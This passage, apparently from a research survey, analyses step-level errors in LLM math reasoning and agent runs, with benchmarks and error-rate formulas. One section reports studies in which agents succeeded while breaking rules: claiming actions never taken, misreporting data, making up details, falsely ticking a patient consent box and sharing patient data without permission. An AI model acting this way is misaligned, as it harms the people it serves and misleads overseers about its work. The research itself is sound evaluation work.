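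A rescue doesn't show that the original trace had only one mistake, because the model replaced everything after the correction, including any later root errors. Suppose a model gets the faulty step right 60% of the time on its second attempt, and then completes the remaining steps without a mistake half the time. It will rescue 30% of its wrong answers, however many further mistakes the original text contained.

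A failed rescue also doesn't show that a trace had several mistakes. The procedure accepted a new step because it was different, even if it was also wrong, and the model could make another mistake later. The procedure also never retried the arithmetic traces that had a wrong answer but no marked mistake. The rescue rate is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of traces with one root error.

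The right answers that became wrong originally came from traces that contained a mistake. Most of the percentages for these losses are based on only 45 traces per task, so one trace changes them by about two points. The percentages also include traces without mistakes, which the procedure left alone. In word sorting, at least 11 of the 45 traces with right answers contained a mistake, and restarting made five of the answers wrong. If exactly 11 contained a mistake, that is nearly half of them.

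Restarting improves overall accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy is low enough. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled objects task, it would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. The rates of gain and loss implied by these figures put the break-even point at an initial accuracy of about 87%.

To find out whether the first mistake in a solution was the only one that mattered, a researcher would have to correct it and keep the later steps, changing only what depends on it. For *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), annotators did part of this test when they checked model-written corrections of student solutions. They judged whether each correction was mathematically sound and whether it resembled the student's approach up to the first error, but a correction could pass both checks and still replace everything after that error.

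Researchers can also plant an error. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) took the correct conclusion of a trace, altered it slightly and gave it to the model as its first step. The model often failed to recover, and accuracy fell significantly. One early error can therefore be enough to cause a wrong answer, but the experiment can't show how many errors models make on their own.

### Separating root errors from inherited ones

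Counting root errors requires knowing which earlier steps each step relies on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, record these links explicitly. A step's premises are the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. Once the premises are known, the method checks each step in three stages:

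1. Check the step's calculations on their own.
2. Check whether the step follows logically from its premises.
3. If it passes both checks, see whether any of its premises is wrong.

Mukherjee and colleagues say a step has a native error if it fails either of the first two checks, and an accumulation error if it passes both but has a wrong premise. These correspond to root and inherited errors. In the example of the hall, step 5 takes the number of seats, 100, from step 3 and multiplies it by £8. The multiplication is correct but the 100 is wrong, so the error is inherited. Step 4 relies on steps 2 and 3 but doesn't follow from them, because 100 isn't three times 50. Its error is therefore a root error, even though its premises are also wrong.

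Mukherjee and colleagues used the model o1-preview to apply these labels to 607 solutions to primary-school and competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote the solutions. Of these, 203 had right answers, 214 had wrong answers, and 190 were originally correct solutions into which GPT-4o had inserted errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the error labels in five.

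The collection has 764 steps with root errors and 741 with inherited ones, so an annotator who counted both would report about twice as many errors as one who counted only root errors. The 404 solutions with wrong answers or inserted errors have an average of at most 1.9 root errors each (764 divided by 404), since some of the root errors may be in solutions with right answers.

However, the average for naturally wrong answers could be higher than 1.9. If GPT-4o inserted exactly one root error into each of its 190 solutions, and the right-answer solutions had none, the 214 naturally wrong ones would average about 2.7 root errors. Even an exact average would not show what share of solutions have a single root error. An average of 2 could mean that every solution has two, or that three quarters have one and the rest have five.

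Premise links also help with automatic counting. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B correctly labelled only 12% of inherited errors when it read all the preceding text, but 57.5% when it first identified each step's premises and then checked the step against those alone. Because it still mislabelled the rest, a count of wrong steps from such a system needs checking by hand.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of links in a tool that helps people trace errors to their source. In the paper's example, a model is asked how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. It gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts 1992 from 2025. A logic check passes the subtraction because it follows from the stated date, so finding the root error requires a separate fact check.

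### Labels that go past the first error

The labels in PRM800K, MR-GSM8K, BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench stop at the first error, so they can't be used to count the root errors in a solution.

DeltaBench's annotators judged every section of a trace. He et al. report that wrong sections are less common than correct ones, but they don't give the number of wrong sections per trace. The dataset is public, so anyone could count them, but that would not be a count of root errors. Annotators recorded only the first faulty step in a wrong section, so a section with three separate mistakes counts once. Two wrong sections may also share one root error.

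The labelling rules of Yang and colleagues would give slightly more information, because they count steps as right again once a trace has recovered from a mistake. If a trace goes wrong, recovers and then goes wrong again, the second wrong stretch usually begins with a new root error, though it could also begin with a return to the number the model had just corrected. The number of separate wrong stretches is therefore a rough minimum for the number of root errors, but one stretch can contain several.

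For harder problems, Hard2Verify's labels average 3.9 wrong steps per solution, counting inherited errors and including solutions with no errors. Like the averages from premise-linked labels, this average doesn't show how many solutions had exactly one root error.

### The single-error share by difficulty

Based on data from Wei and colleagues, an estimated 12% to 46% of wrong answers to primary-school problems needed only one small repair, with about a third as a reasonable middle estimate. This applies to one weak model from 2022. Sampling error widens the range, since the 46% figure is 23 cases out of 50, which is compatible with a true share of about 32% to 61%.

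These collections don't show what share of wrong answers to competition and olympiad mathematics problems contain only one bad step, or even whether most do. The premise-linked labels cover some competition problems, but Mukherjee and colleagues report their error counts for all four of their problem sets combined.

The share may fall as problems get harder. Suppose five steps remain after the first error, and each has a 5% chance of introducing a new root error. About 77% of such traces will have no further root errors. If the chance is 20%, about 33% will have none. Solutions to harder problems also tend to have more steps, and each additional step is another chance for a new error.

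This calculation assumes that mistakes after the first are independent and equally likely at every step, which may not be true. A model might misread a hard problem as an easier one and solve that without another mistake. Confusion about one idea could also cause several mistakes in a row. To settle the question, researchers would need a random sample of wrong answers at each difficulty level, with every root error marked. With 200 wrong answers per level, sampling error would be at most about seven percentage points either way.

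## Step errors in agent runs that fail and that succeed

A failed agent run, like a wrong answer in mathematics, may come from one mistake or several. The evidence is harder to interpret for agents because their steps are actions as well as statements.

An agent often has to act before it can know whether the action will help. Opening a web page that turns out to be empty is a reasonable step, so exploration needs a different label from error. Some actions, such as sending an email, also have effects that no later step can reverse, whereas a model can correct a wrong subtraction two lines later.

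To decide whether an agent succeeded, a program usually checks the final state of some system rather than an answer. For example, it might check whether an airline's database contains the right booking. An agent can pass this check after giving the customer false information, because the database doesn't record the conversation. It can also fail without making a false statement or taking an incorrect action, if it stops before finishing the work.

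In the following invented run, a customer wants a hotel room in Leeds for 12 May and asks whether the hotel has parking.

| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches for rooms in Leeds on 12 May | +1 | Makes progress |
| 2. Opens the first hotel's page, which fails to load | 0 | Reasonable, but yields nothing |
| 3. Opens the second hotel's page and finds a non-refundable room | +1 | Makes progress |
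| 4. Books the room for 21 May | −1 | Wrong date |
| 5. Tells the customer that the room is ready for their trip | −1 | Relies on step 4 |
| 6. Adds the booking to the customer's calendar | −1 | Relies on step 4 |
| 7. Looks up the parking and describes it correctly | +1 | Doesn't depend on the date |

The agent made one mistake, but three of the seven steps (43%) count as wrong. Noticing the mistake at step 5 would not have undone it, because the hotel doesn't give refunds.

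### Step labels for 1,000 agent runs

The labels in the example follow the rules in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, March 2026). Its annotators labelled all 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs. Each message from the agent counts as one step. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

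Five models from 2025 each attempted the same 200 tasks: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and two Qwen3 models with 4 and 30 billion parameters. Fifty tasks came from each of four benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and GAIA has harder research questions that require web searches and files. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right software functions over several turns. In τ²-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer of a business such as an airline or a shop.

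| Benchmark | Outcome | Runs | Average steps | Wrong | Neutral | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Failed | 89 | 5.2 | 64.6% | 9.9% | 25.5% |
| HotpotQA | Succeeded | 161 | 2.7 | 14.0% | 3.7% | 82.3% |
| GAIA | Failed | 167 | 7.8 | 62.6% | 10.2% | 27.1% |
| GAIA | Succeeded | 83 | 4.0 | 12.4% | 6.7% | 80.9% |
| BFCL | Failed | 148 | 9.6 | 31.9% | 3.9% | 64.3% |
| BFCL | Succeeded | 102 | 11.5 | 3.8% | 4.3% | 91.8% |
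| τ²-bench | Failed | 124 | 15.8 | 48.0% | 4.7% | 47.3% |
| τ²-bench | Succeeded | 126 | 12.6 | 8.0% | 2.6% | 89.3% |

Fan and colleagues kept every run, so the proportion of failures reflects how often these models fail on these tasks. But they chose tasks that differed as much as possible, so the tasks are more varied than they would be in ordinary use.

Neutral steps are most common on GAIA, where agents have to search without knowing where the answer is. Examples include a valid web address that returns an error, a restatement that adds nothing, and a search whose value is unclear. But an agent that repeats a failed action without changing its approach gets −1. Counting neutral steps as wrong would raise the error rate in successful GAIA runs from 12.4% to 19.1%.

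Two people labelled each run independently. Both had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models. They agreed on 89.1% of steps and settled the rest by discussion. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767. The carry-forward rule probably raised agreement, because two annotators who agree on where an error starts and ends will also agree on the steps in between.

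The annotators could also see official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, which may have made them agree with each other more often. To test this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 runs without the models' suggestions, and this group matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The suggestions may have had some influence, but the annotators did not just copy them, since each model matched the final labels on only 67% to 72% of steps.

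### Whether failures come from accumulated mistakes

In failed runs, 31.9% to 64.6% of steps are wrong, compared with 3.8% to 14.0% in successful runs. Fan and colleagues infer that runs fail because local mistakes accumulate, not because of a single wrong action.

Their labelling rule undermines this inference. Suppose a run has n steps, the agent makes its only mistake at step k, and everything afterwards depends on it. Then:

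share of wrong steps = (n − k + 1) / n

If a run has eight steps, one mistake at step 4 makes steps 4 through 8 wrong, or 62.5% of the run. Failed GAIA runs average 7.8 steps and have a step error rate of 62.6%. One mistake at step 9 of 16 gives 50%, close to the 48.0% for τ²-bench, and one at step 8 of 10 gives 30%, close to the 31.9% for BFCL. These rates are consistent with a single uncorrected mistake in each failed run, but equally consistent with several.

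The positions of the first errors also fit the single-mistake explanation, because an early mistake can affect more of the later steps. On HotpotQA and GAIA, which have the highest shares of wrong steps, many first errors come at step 1, often because the agent wrote an invalid tool call or had no workable search strategy. On τ²-bench, agents tend to start well and go wrong later, when they break a company policy or misread a new request.

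*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Three computer science students read 50 failed runs from two older collections and marked steps that contradicted the task, an earlier observation or the agent's own reasoning. A step counted as wrong only if all three students marked it and cited evidence. They found 381 wrong steps out of 1,373, or 7.6 per run.

One step in each run already had a label as the cause of the failure. The students classified the other 331 wrong steps by what happened next:

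- The agent later repaired 205 of them (62%).
- Another 104 (31%) persisted, because a later step still relied on the mistake.
- The remaining 22 (7%) went unrepaired but had no effect, as when an agent counted four search results as two and never used the count.

Failed runs therefore contain many mistakes, as Fan and colleagues believe, but most cannot have caused the failure, because the agent repaired them or never used them. On average, only about two mistakes per run persisted besides the labelled cause, and some of those may have resulted from it. The students also found the classification difficult. Their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among three or more raters, was 0.54 on whether a step was wrong and 0.38 on what became of the error.

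The evidence does not establish how many independent mistakes a typical failed run contains. It does show that the number of wrong steps is a poor guide, because one mistake can make many steps wrong and agents recover from most of their mistakes.

### Why a weak model can score well per step

The smallest model in Fan and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. All five models attempted the same tasks, so the high share wasn't due to easier tasks. Fan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B tended to stop early on difficult tasks, which left fewer later steps for its mistakes to affect.

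Suppose two agents fail the same task, and every step after an agent's first mistake is also wrong. Agent A makes its first mistake at step 4 and gives up after step 5, so two of its five steps are wrong (40%). Agent B makes its first mistake at step 8 and continues to step 20, so 13 of its 20 steps are wrong (65%). Agent B has the higher per-step error rate even though it got further before going wrong.

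The first-error rate avoids this problem because it ignores everything after the first mistake. Agent A made one first error in four steps at risk (25%), and Agent B made one in eight (12.5%). But an agent that makes one sensible search and then stops has a first-error rate of zero and has achieved nothing, so a per-step rate for agents is only informative alongside the success rate.

The rules of a benchmark can have a similar effect. In BFCL, a round ends as soon as the agent sends a message without calling a tool. Failed runs are therefore shorter than successful ones in BFCL, but not in the other three benchmarks. This may partly explain why failed BFCL runs have the lowest share of wrong steps of the four.

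### Labelling one decisive step

Knowing where a failure began may help someone repair an agent more than knowing how many steps were wrong. Several datasets therefore label only the decisive step in each failed run. The best known, Who&When (2025), has 184 failed runs by teams of cooperating agents. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average about 9 steps, and people designed the teams for the other 58, which average about 52 steps.

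Qi and colleagues restate the Who&When definition, under which a step is decisive when the run would have succeeded if the agent had acted correctly at that step, with all earlier steps unchanged and the rest of the run unfolding correctly. If several steps qualify, annotators choose the earliest.

Taken literally, this condition is too easy to meet. If everything after the correction goes right, correcting almost any mistake, even one the agent later repaired, produces a success. The earliest decisive step would then nearly always be the first error. Qi and colleagues prevent this in TrajErrBench, their collection of 486 failed runs, by telling annotators to skip mistakes that the agent later corrected or that never affected the outcome.

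One of their examples shows the difference. A customer of a simulated airline wants to change two flights and, if it costs no more than $200, upgrade to business class. Upgrading both flights would cost $408, so the customer asks about upgrading only the outbound one. At step 25, the agent offers to do this for $152, although the airline requires all flights in a reservation to be in the same class. The booking system then charges for two business-class seats, the payment fails, and the agent tries other ways of paying before transferring the customer to a human.

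Annotators marked step 25 as decisive. The agent's mistakes at steps 9 and 13 did not cause the failure. At step 9 it ignored the customer's preferred flight times but still found a suitable flight, and at step 13 it left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations. The payment errors after step 25 are easier to notice, but they happened only because the agent was trying to carry out an impossible plan.

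The conspicuous consequences of an error can mislead anyone looking for the cause of a failed run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Who&When in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The agent tries to recover over the following steps, but those attempts also fail. A reader who judges each step separately may identify one of them as the cause instead of the click.

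TrajErrBench has 400 customer-service runs from τ²-bench, averaging 29 steps, and 86 programming runs from SWE-Bench Pro, averaging 120. Three people labelled each run. They knew why it had failed, and they could see the steps that three language models had proposed. A label counted if at least two people chose the same step.

Pairs of annotators agreed on 91.2% of the customer-service labels and 66.7% of the programming labels. For the second figure, Qi and colleagues excluded the 24 of 110 programming runs on which no two annotators agreed. Including those runs would lower the agreement to about 52%.

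Annotators also can't test their choice by running the agent again, so they judge from the text what would have happened if it had acted differently. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, object to the definition for this reason and because several mistakes can jointly cause a failure that no single correction would prevent. They propose marking every step that invents a fact, makes a bad tool call or ignores a tool's error message, if the problem contributes to the failure and the agent never corrects it.

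This definition better suits runs with several causes, but an annotator still has to judge what contributed. The original definition is more useful for someone who can make only one repair. Each run in Who&When has one decisive step because the labelling rule requires it, so this is not evidence that one mistake usually causes a failure.

### Guessing the decisive step from its position

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (October 2026) asked how often someone could find the decisive step without reading the run. They tried always naming the first step, always naming the middle one and always naming the last. The table gives the best rule for each set of failed runs.

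| Failed runs | Number | Best rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail, Llama-3.1-8B | 110 | Last | 96% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | Last | 88% |
| τ-bench airline, Llama-3.1-70B | 39 | Last | 67% |
| τ-bench airline, Gemma-2-27B | 27 | Last | 41% |
| τ-bench airline, Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | Last | 15% |
| Who&When, teams assembled by an algorithm | 126 | First | 16% |
| Who&When, teams designed by people | 58 | Last | 12% |
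| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 120 | Middle | 5% |

A fixed guess is a strong baseline only in the first three rows, although even 12% is better than the best result in the original Who&When study on the same 58 runs. The high figures come mostly from how Naagarajan and Streif labeled the τ-bench runs. τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, scores a run by the final state of a database, so a researcher can replay the run and test each change the agent made.

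Naagarajan and Streif looked for the earliest change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the required database, and labelled it as decisive. If there was no such change, the agent could still have completed the task when it stopped, and they labelled the point where it gave up, which is nearly always at or near the end. Some runs, including 14 of the 34 airline failures by the smaller Llama model, consisted of a single action, which is both first and last.

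In a larger set of 596 failures by that model, only 66 (11.1%) contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In those runs, the decisive step tended to fall near the middle of the run, and the fixed guesses did little better than chance.

This replay is also the best available measure of how often an agent's mistakes are irreversible, at least within the database. The share varies too much across agents and settings for one figure to be a good guide to another. It was 2% for the small Llama model on retail tasks and 36% on airline tasks. For GPT-4.1 on τ²-bench, it was 63% on retail tasks and 87% on telecom tasks.

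Other runs have too many errors for a single label to describe. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes TRAIL as a collection of 148 agent traces in which human annotators marked every error they found. Naagarajan and Streif analysed 143 of these traces and found that 81.1% had errors in more than one place, with an average of four. Labelling only one decisive step per trace would leave most of those errors out of the data. TRAIL's counts, however, don't show which errors mattered to the outcome.

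### Successful runs that broke the rules

An agent that completes its task may still have broken rules along the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often this happened on τ-bench, and *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) did the same for τ²-bench with a tool called AgentPex. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, November 2026) presents 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care.

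| Study | Agents | Successes with a violation | Judge | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking, Mistral-Large-3 | 27% to 78%, depending on the model and domain | GPT-5 | All 131 flagged airline successes, plus a sample of 150 verdicts |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 of 58 (83%) | GPT-5 mini | 15 verdicts and a sample of the extracted rules |
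| Vasudevan and colleagues | 14 models | 254 of 921 (28%) | A program with fixed rules | Advocates specified the outcomes and forbidden actions |

The 83% includes many trivial violations. GPT-5 mini extracted rules from each agent's instructions and then checked the run against them. In 449 of the 723 violations recorded across all the Claude runs, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade. Fan and colleagues' instructions for model judges explicitly allow this, although a quarter of their runs also come from τ²-bench.

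In one run with a perfect score, a customer asked the agent to cancel two flights booked by mistake, and it did so. AgentPex flagged four messages that combined text with a tool call. It also flagged the agent's remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense", because the rules banned subjective comments, and the agent's failure to check that the cancellations had gone through. GPT-5 mini had included that check in its predicted plan for the task. The check is sensible, but the airline's rules did not necessarily require it.

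Some violations were more serious. Sharma and colleagues found seven cases in which another model, o4-mini, changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. They don't report how many of the 48 perfect-score runs contained a violation this serious. Their human check confirmed all 13 violations it covered, which suggests that the flags are mostly accurate but doesn't show how much the violations mattered.

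Cao and colleagues used a narrower set of tests. A successful run failed if the agent did any of the following:

- acted against company policy
- misstated that policy
- misreported data
- claimed an action it hadn't performed, or otherwise misdescribed its actions
- went against the customer's stated wishes
- left a question unanswered without explanation

GPT-5 broke at least one of these rules in about 27% of its successes on both airline and retail tasks. Kimi-K2-Thinking did so in 38% of its successes on airline tasks and 56% on retail tasks, and Mistral-Large-3 did so in 78% and 76%. On retail tasks, Mistral had a higher success rate than Kimi (68% against 61%), but Kimi had a higher rate of success without violations (27% against 16%).

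The researchers read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model. Most of the rest involved differences in wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable", or faults in the simulation. False alarms are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but the check doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs.

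Many of these violations could harm a customer. Mistral invented flight details and miscalculated refunds, and GPT-5 repeatedly said it would do something once the customer confirmed, then never did it. But Cao and colleagues count every violation equally, so the 27% to 78% includes small misstatements along with forbidden transactions.

BABA-Bench has the least subjective grading. When an agent acts, a program checks whether the agent has permission, whether it has evidence for the facts it uses and whether the case forbids the action. However, a language model translates the agent's written requests into operations that the program can process, and Vasudevan and colleagues did not measure how accurate this translation was in the graded runs. They also left out 134 rules about conduct that would have required judgement, so some runs that passed may have broken those rules.

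In the 254 successful runs with a violation, the agent acted without a necessary permission in 164, used a claim or took an action without evidence in 126, and took a forbidden action in 88. Some runs had more than one kind of violation. Most of the permission failures concerned the patient's consent. Across successful and unsuccessful runs, agents acted without a necessary permission 1,365 times, including 584 times when they exchanged patient information without consent.

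In one case, a patient wanted a mobility scooter and allowed the agent to contact a primary care office. The agent filled in the consent form and ticked a box confirming that the patient had reviewed how to withdraw consent, though it had never discussed this with the patient. It later gave the patient's date of birth and insurance number to a wheelchair clinic that the patient had not authorised. All 16 runs that reached the required outcomes in this case included a false statement on the consent form.

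Successful runs with a violation averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those without one. When the same model succeeded in the same case both with and without a violation, the run with the violation was six steps longer on average, so the violations were not shortcuts. In 68% of the combinations of model and case in which an agent lacked a permission, it lacked one in at least two of the three attempts, so running the agent again would often produce the same violation.

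### Comparing agent rates with mathematical ones

Agents broke a rule in 28% of successful BABA-Bench runs. This is the closest agent equivalent of a false-positive rate in mathematics, and it also rises with difficulty, from 11% on the easiest cases to 24% on the middle group and 45% on the hardest.

As in mathematics, part of the reason may be that sound routes are harder to find. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that succeeded without a violation rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other.

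Fan and colleagues' error rates for successful runs, 3.8% to 14.0%, are not comparable with the 28% or with false-positive rates in mathematics, because they are shares of steps, not runs. They can still be used to calculate an upper limit on the share of successful runs that contain a wrong step. If the percentages pool all the steps, successful HotpotQA runs average 2.7 × 0.14 = 0.38 wrong steps, so at most 38% of them contain one or more. The limit is about 50% for GAIA and 44% for BFCL. Successful τ²-bench runs average about one wrong step each, so there is no useful limit for that benchmark. The true shares are probably lower than these limits, because the carry-forward rule tends to concentrate wrong steps in the same runs.

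The definition of an error matters for both mathematical solutions and agent runs, but in different ways. Fan and colleagues told model judges that a false statement could count as neutral if nothing depended on it, whereas Yeadon and colleagues counted such statements as errors. Unlike a mathematical solution, an agent run can break a rule without containing a false statement, for example when the agent shares accurate records without permission.

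The mathematical test of severity, whether correcting the error changes the answer, doesn't work for many agent errors. The patient gets the scooter whether or not the agent misused the consent form, but the clinic still has the patient's details. The seriousness of an agent's violation depends on what it did to the people involved and whether anyone can undo that.

Failed runs are the hardest to compare because an agent can fail by doing too little, and not only in the small models that Naagarajan and Streif tested. Of the 1,053 BABA-Bench runs that did not reach every required outcome, 744 (71%) ended because the agent declared itself finished before completing the required work. To estimate the share of flawed runs from the failure rate, as one can in mathematics, one must first decide whether stopping too soon counts as a wrong step.

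## From per-step rates to whole-trace rates

The share of wrong steps in successful agent runs gives only an upper limit on how many of those runs contain an error. The first-error rate, the chance that a step is wrong when every earlier step was correct, directly gives the share of traces with no errors.

### Multiplying along the trace

A trace is wholly sound if it gets past every step without a first error. Write h(t) for the first-error rate at step t. A share 1 − h(1) of traces get past step 1. Of those, a share 1 − h(2) get past step 2, and so on to the last step, n. Multiplying the shares gives:

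P(all n steps sound) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

In the bakery example, the first-error rates were 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2 at the first three steps and zero at the last two. Subtracting each rate from 1 and multiplying the results gives 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/4, which matches the one sound trace out of four.

The formula doesn't assume that errors at different steps are independent, because each rate already takes the earlier steps as sound. It does need a separate rate for every step, which few datasets are large enough to provide. If the rate is the same at every step, the formula shortens to:

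P(all n steps sound) = (1 − h)ⁿ

For the bakery traces, the pooled rate of 3/11 gives 20% instead of the true 25%. The next table applies the short formula to longer traces.

| First-error rate | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% |

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives an upper bound of e^(−hn), where h is the per-step error rate and n is the number of steps. The bound is close to the exact value when h is small, so the result depends mostly on the product hn. At a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is 36.8%.

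Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the length at which the chance of a sound trace falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − h)

With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of an error-free trace drops below one half at 69 steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes the same calculation. With a 0.1% error rate, the chance stays above one half until 693 steps. Improving per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it makes traces ten times as long feasible.

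Under the same formula, the per-step error rate depends on how the text is divided into steps. Merging ten steps with a 5% error rate into five pairs raises the per-step rate to 9.75%, since a pair fails if either of its steps does. The chance that the whole trace is sound stays at 59.9%.

### Working backwards from ProcessBench

If a share f of traces contain an error, and all of them have n steps and a constant rate, then:

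h = 1 − (1 − f)^(1/n)

Applying this to the right-answer solutions in ProcessBench gives a first-error rate for each level of difficulty.

| Problem set | Solutions with a flawed step | Estimated average steps | Implied first-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.7% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 6.2 | 3.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 8.8 | 4.3% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 8.0 | 8.7% |

The per-step error rate is about twelve times as high on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K. At GSM8K's rate, only about 5% of Omni-MATH solutions would be flawed.

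These are rough estimates. Zheng and colleagues report average lengths for sound solutions and for flawed ones, but the flawed group includes solutions with wrong answers. The lengths in the table are based on the assumption that flawed solutions are equally long on average whether their answers are right or wrong.

Using an average length also makes the per-step error rate look slightly too low, because short solutions are more likely to be sound than long ones. Suppose half the solutions have 4 steps, half have 12, and the true rate is 8.7%. About 51.5% of them will be sound, and someone who assumes they all have 8 steps will calculate a rate of 8.0%.

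The discarded solutions matter more. Depending on how many were flawed, the implied rate could range from about 2% to 9% for MATH and from 5% to 13% for Omni-MATH.

All these rates cover only solutions that reached the right answer. They understate how often the models made errors across all solutions, because they leave out most solutions with an error that spoiled the answer.

### Why the share of correct steps gives the wrong result

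Putting the share of wrong steps into the formula in place of the first-error rate can give a badly wrong result. For example, Hard2Verify's annotators marked 1,080 of 1,860 steps (58%) as correct, and the 200 solutions average 9.3 steps. If steps were independent, the share of wholly correct solutions would be 0.58 to the power 9.3, or about 0.6%, which is roughly one of the 200.

The actual number of wholly correct solutions is 42 out of 200, or 21%. Pandit and colleagues don't state this total, but they report the percentages of wholly correct and flawed solutions that prompted checkers recognised, and those percentages are all multiples of 1/42 and 1/158 respectively.

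Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the most steps of the three models and had the lowest share of correct steps, though still over 50%. Four of its 72 solutions (5.6%) were wholly correct. Pandit and colleagues describe this as a failure to string correct steps together, which is fair given how few solutions succeeded. But if step errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one wholly correct solution. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the remaining 38 wholly correct solutions, out of their 128 (about 30%).

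The calculation fails because Hard2Verify counts a step as wrong if it inherits an earlier error. After one mistake, most later steps tend to be wrong too, so the wrong steps are concentrated in some solutions while others have none.

An invented set of ten solutions with ten steps each has almost the same figures. Two solutions are entirely correct. In the other eight, the first five steps are correct and every later step is wrong, so 60 of the 100 steps are correct. If step errors were independent, about 0.6% of solutions would be entirely correct, but in this set 20% are.

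The first-error rates give the right result. They are zero at every step except step 6, where eight of ten solutions fail, so multiplying the per-step success rates gives 20% sound solutions. Pooling the steps gives eight first errors in 68 steps at risk, or about 12%, far below the 40% of steps marked wrong. Applying this pooled rate to every step still gives 29% sound solutions instead of 20%, because the first errors in this example all come at one step.

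Besides inherited errors, differences in problem difficulty make errors dependent, because errors concentrate in the solutions to harder problems. Suppose half the problems have a first-error rate of 1% per step and half have 20%. Over ten steps, 90.4% of traces in the first group and 10.7% in the second will contain no errors, or 50.6% overall. Using the average rate of 10.5% for every problem would predict only 33%.

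### Combining accuracy with the false-positive rate

Many studies report final-answer accuracy, A, and a false-positive rate, f, but no per-step rate. Multiplying A by 1 − f gives the share of all problems that a model answers correctly with sound steps. For GPT-5.5 in Ren and colleagues' study, this product is 0.481 × 0.790 = 38.0%, although f in that study measures shortcuts instead of flawed steps.

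When f does measure flawed steps, and every wrong answer comes from a flawed trace, A(1 − f) is the share of all traces that are sound and can replace 1 − f in the inverted formula. For example, if a model gets half of its Omni-MATH answers right and has the 51.8% false-positive rate from ProcessBench, 24.1% of its traces are sound. Over eight steps, that implies a first-error rate of 16.3% per step, nearly twice the 8.7% for right answers alone.

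### Why accuracy alone can't fix the rate

A model can make an error and still give the right answer, because it repairs the error, the error doesn't affect the answer, or it reaches the answer by luck. So we can't calculate the first-error rate from final-answer accuracy and the number of steps alone. We could if one error always led to a wrong answer, since accuracy would then equal (1 − h)ⁿ.

Let S be the share of traces that are wholly sound, and r the chance that a flawed trace still ends in the right answer. If sound traces always give the right answer:

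A = S + (1 − S) × r

Here are four invented models with the same accuracy, 80%, on problems that take ten steps.

| Flawed traces that still reach the right answer (r) | Wholly sound traces (S) | False-positive rate | First-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 0% | 2.2% |
| 30% | 71.4% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 33.3% | 58.3% | 10.4% |

The last model makes errors almost five times as often per step as the first, but the two have the same final-answer accuracy. That accuracy gives only a lower bound, here 2.2%, on the first-error rate.

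Experiments suggest that r varies a lot. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* gave two models a slightly altered conclusion as their first step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still reached the right answer 28.5% of the time and Qwen3-8B 37.0%. With the unaltered conclusion, the rates were 94.8% and 71.4%. These rates were below 100% because the models kept reasoning and sometimes abandoned a correct conclusion.

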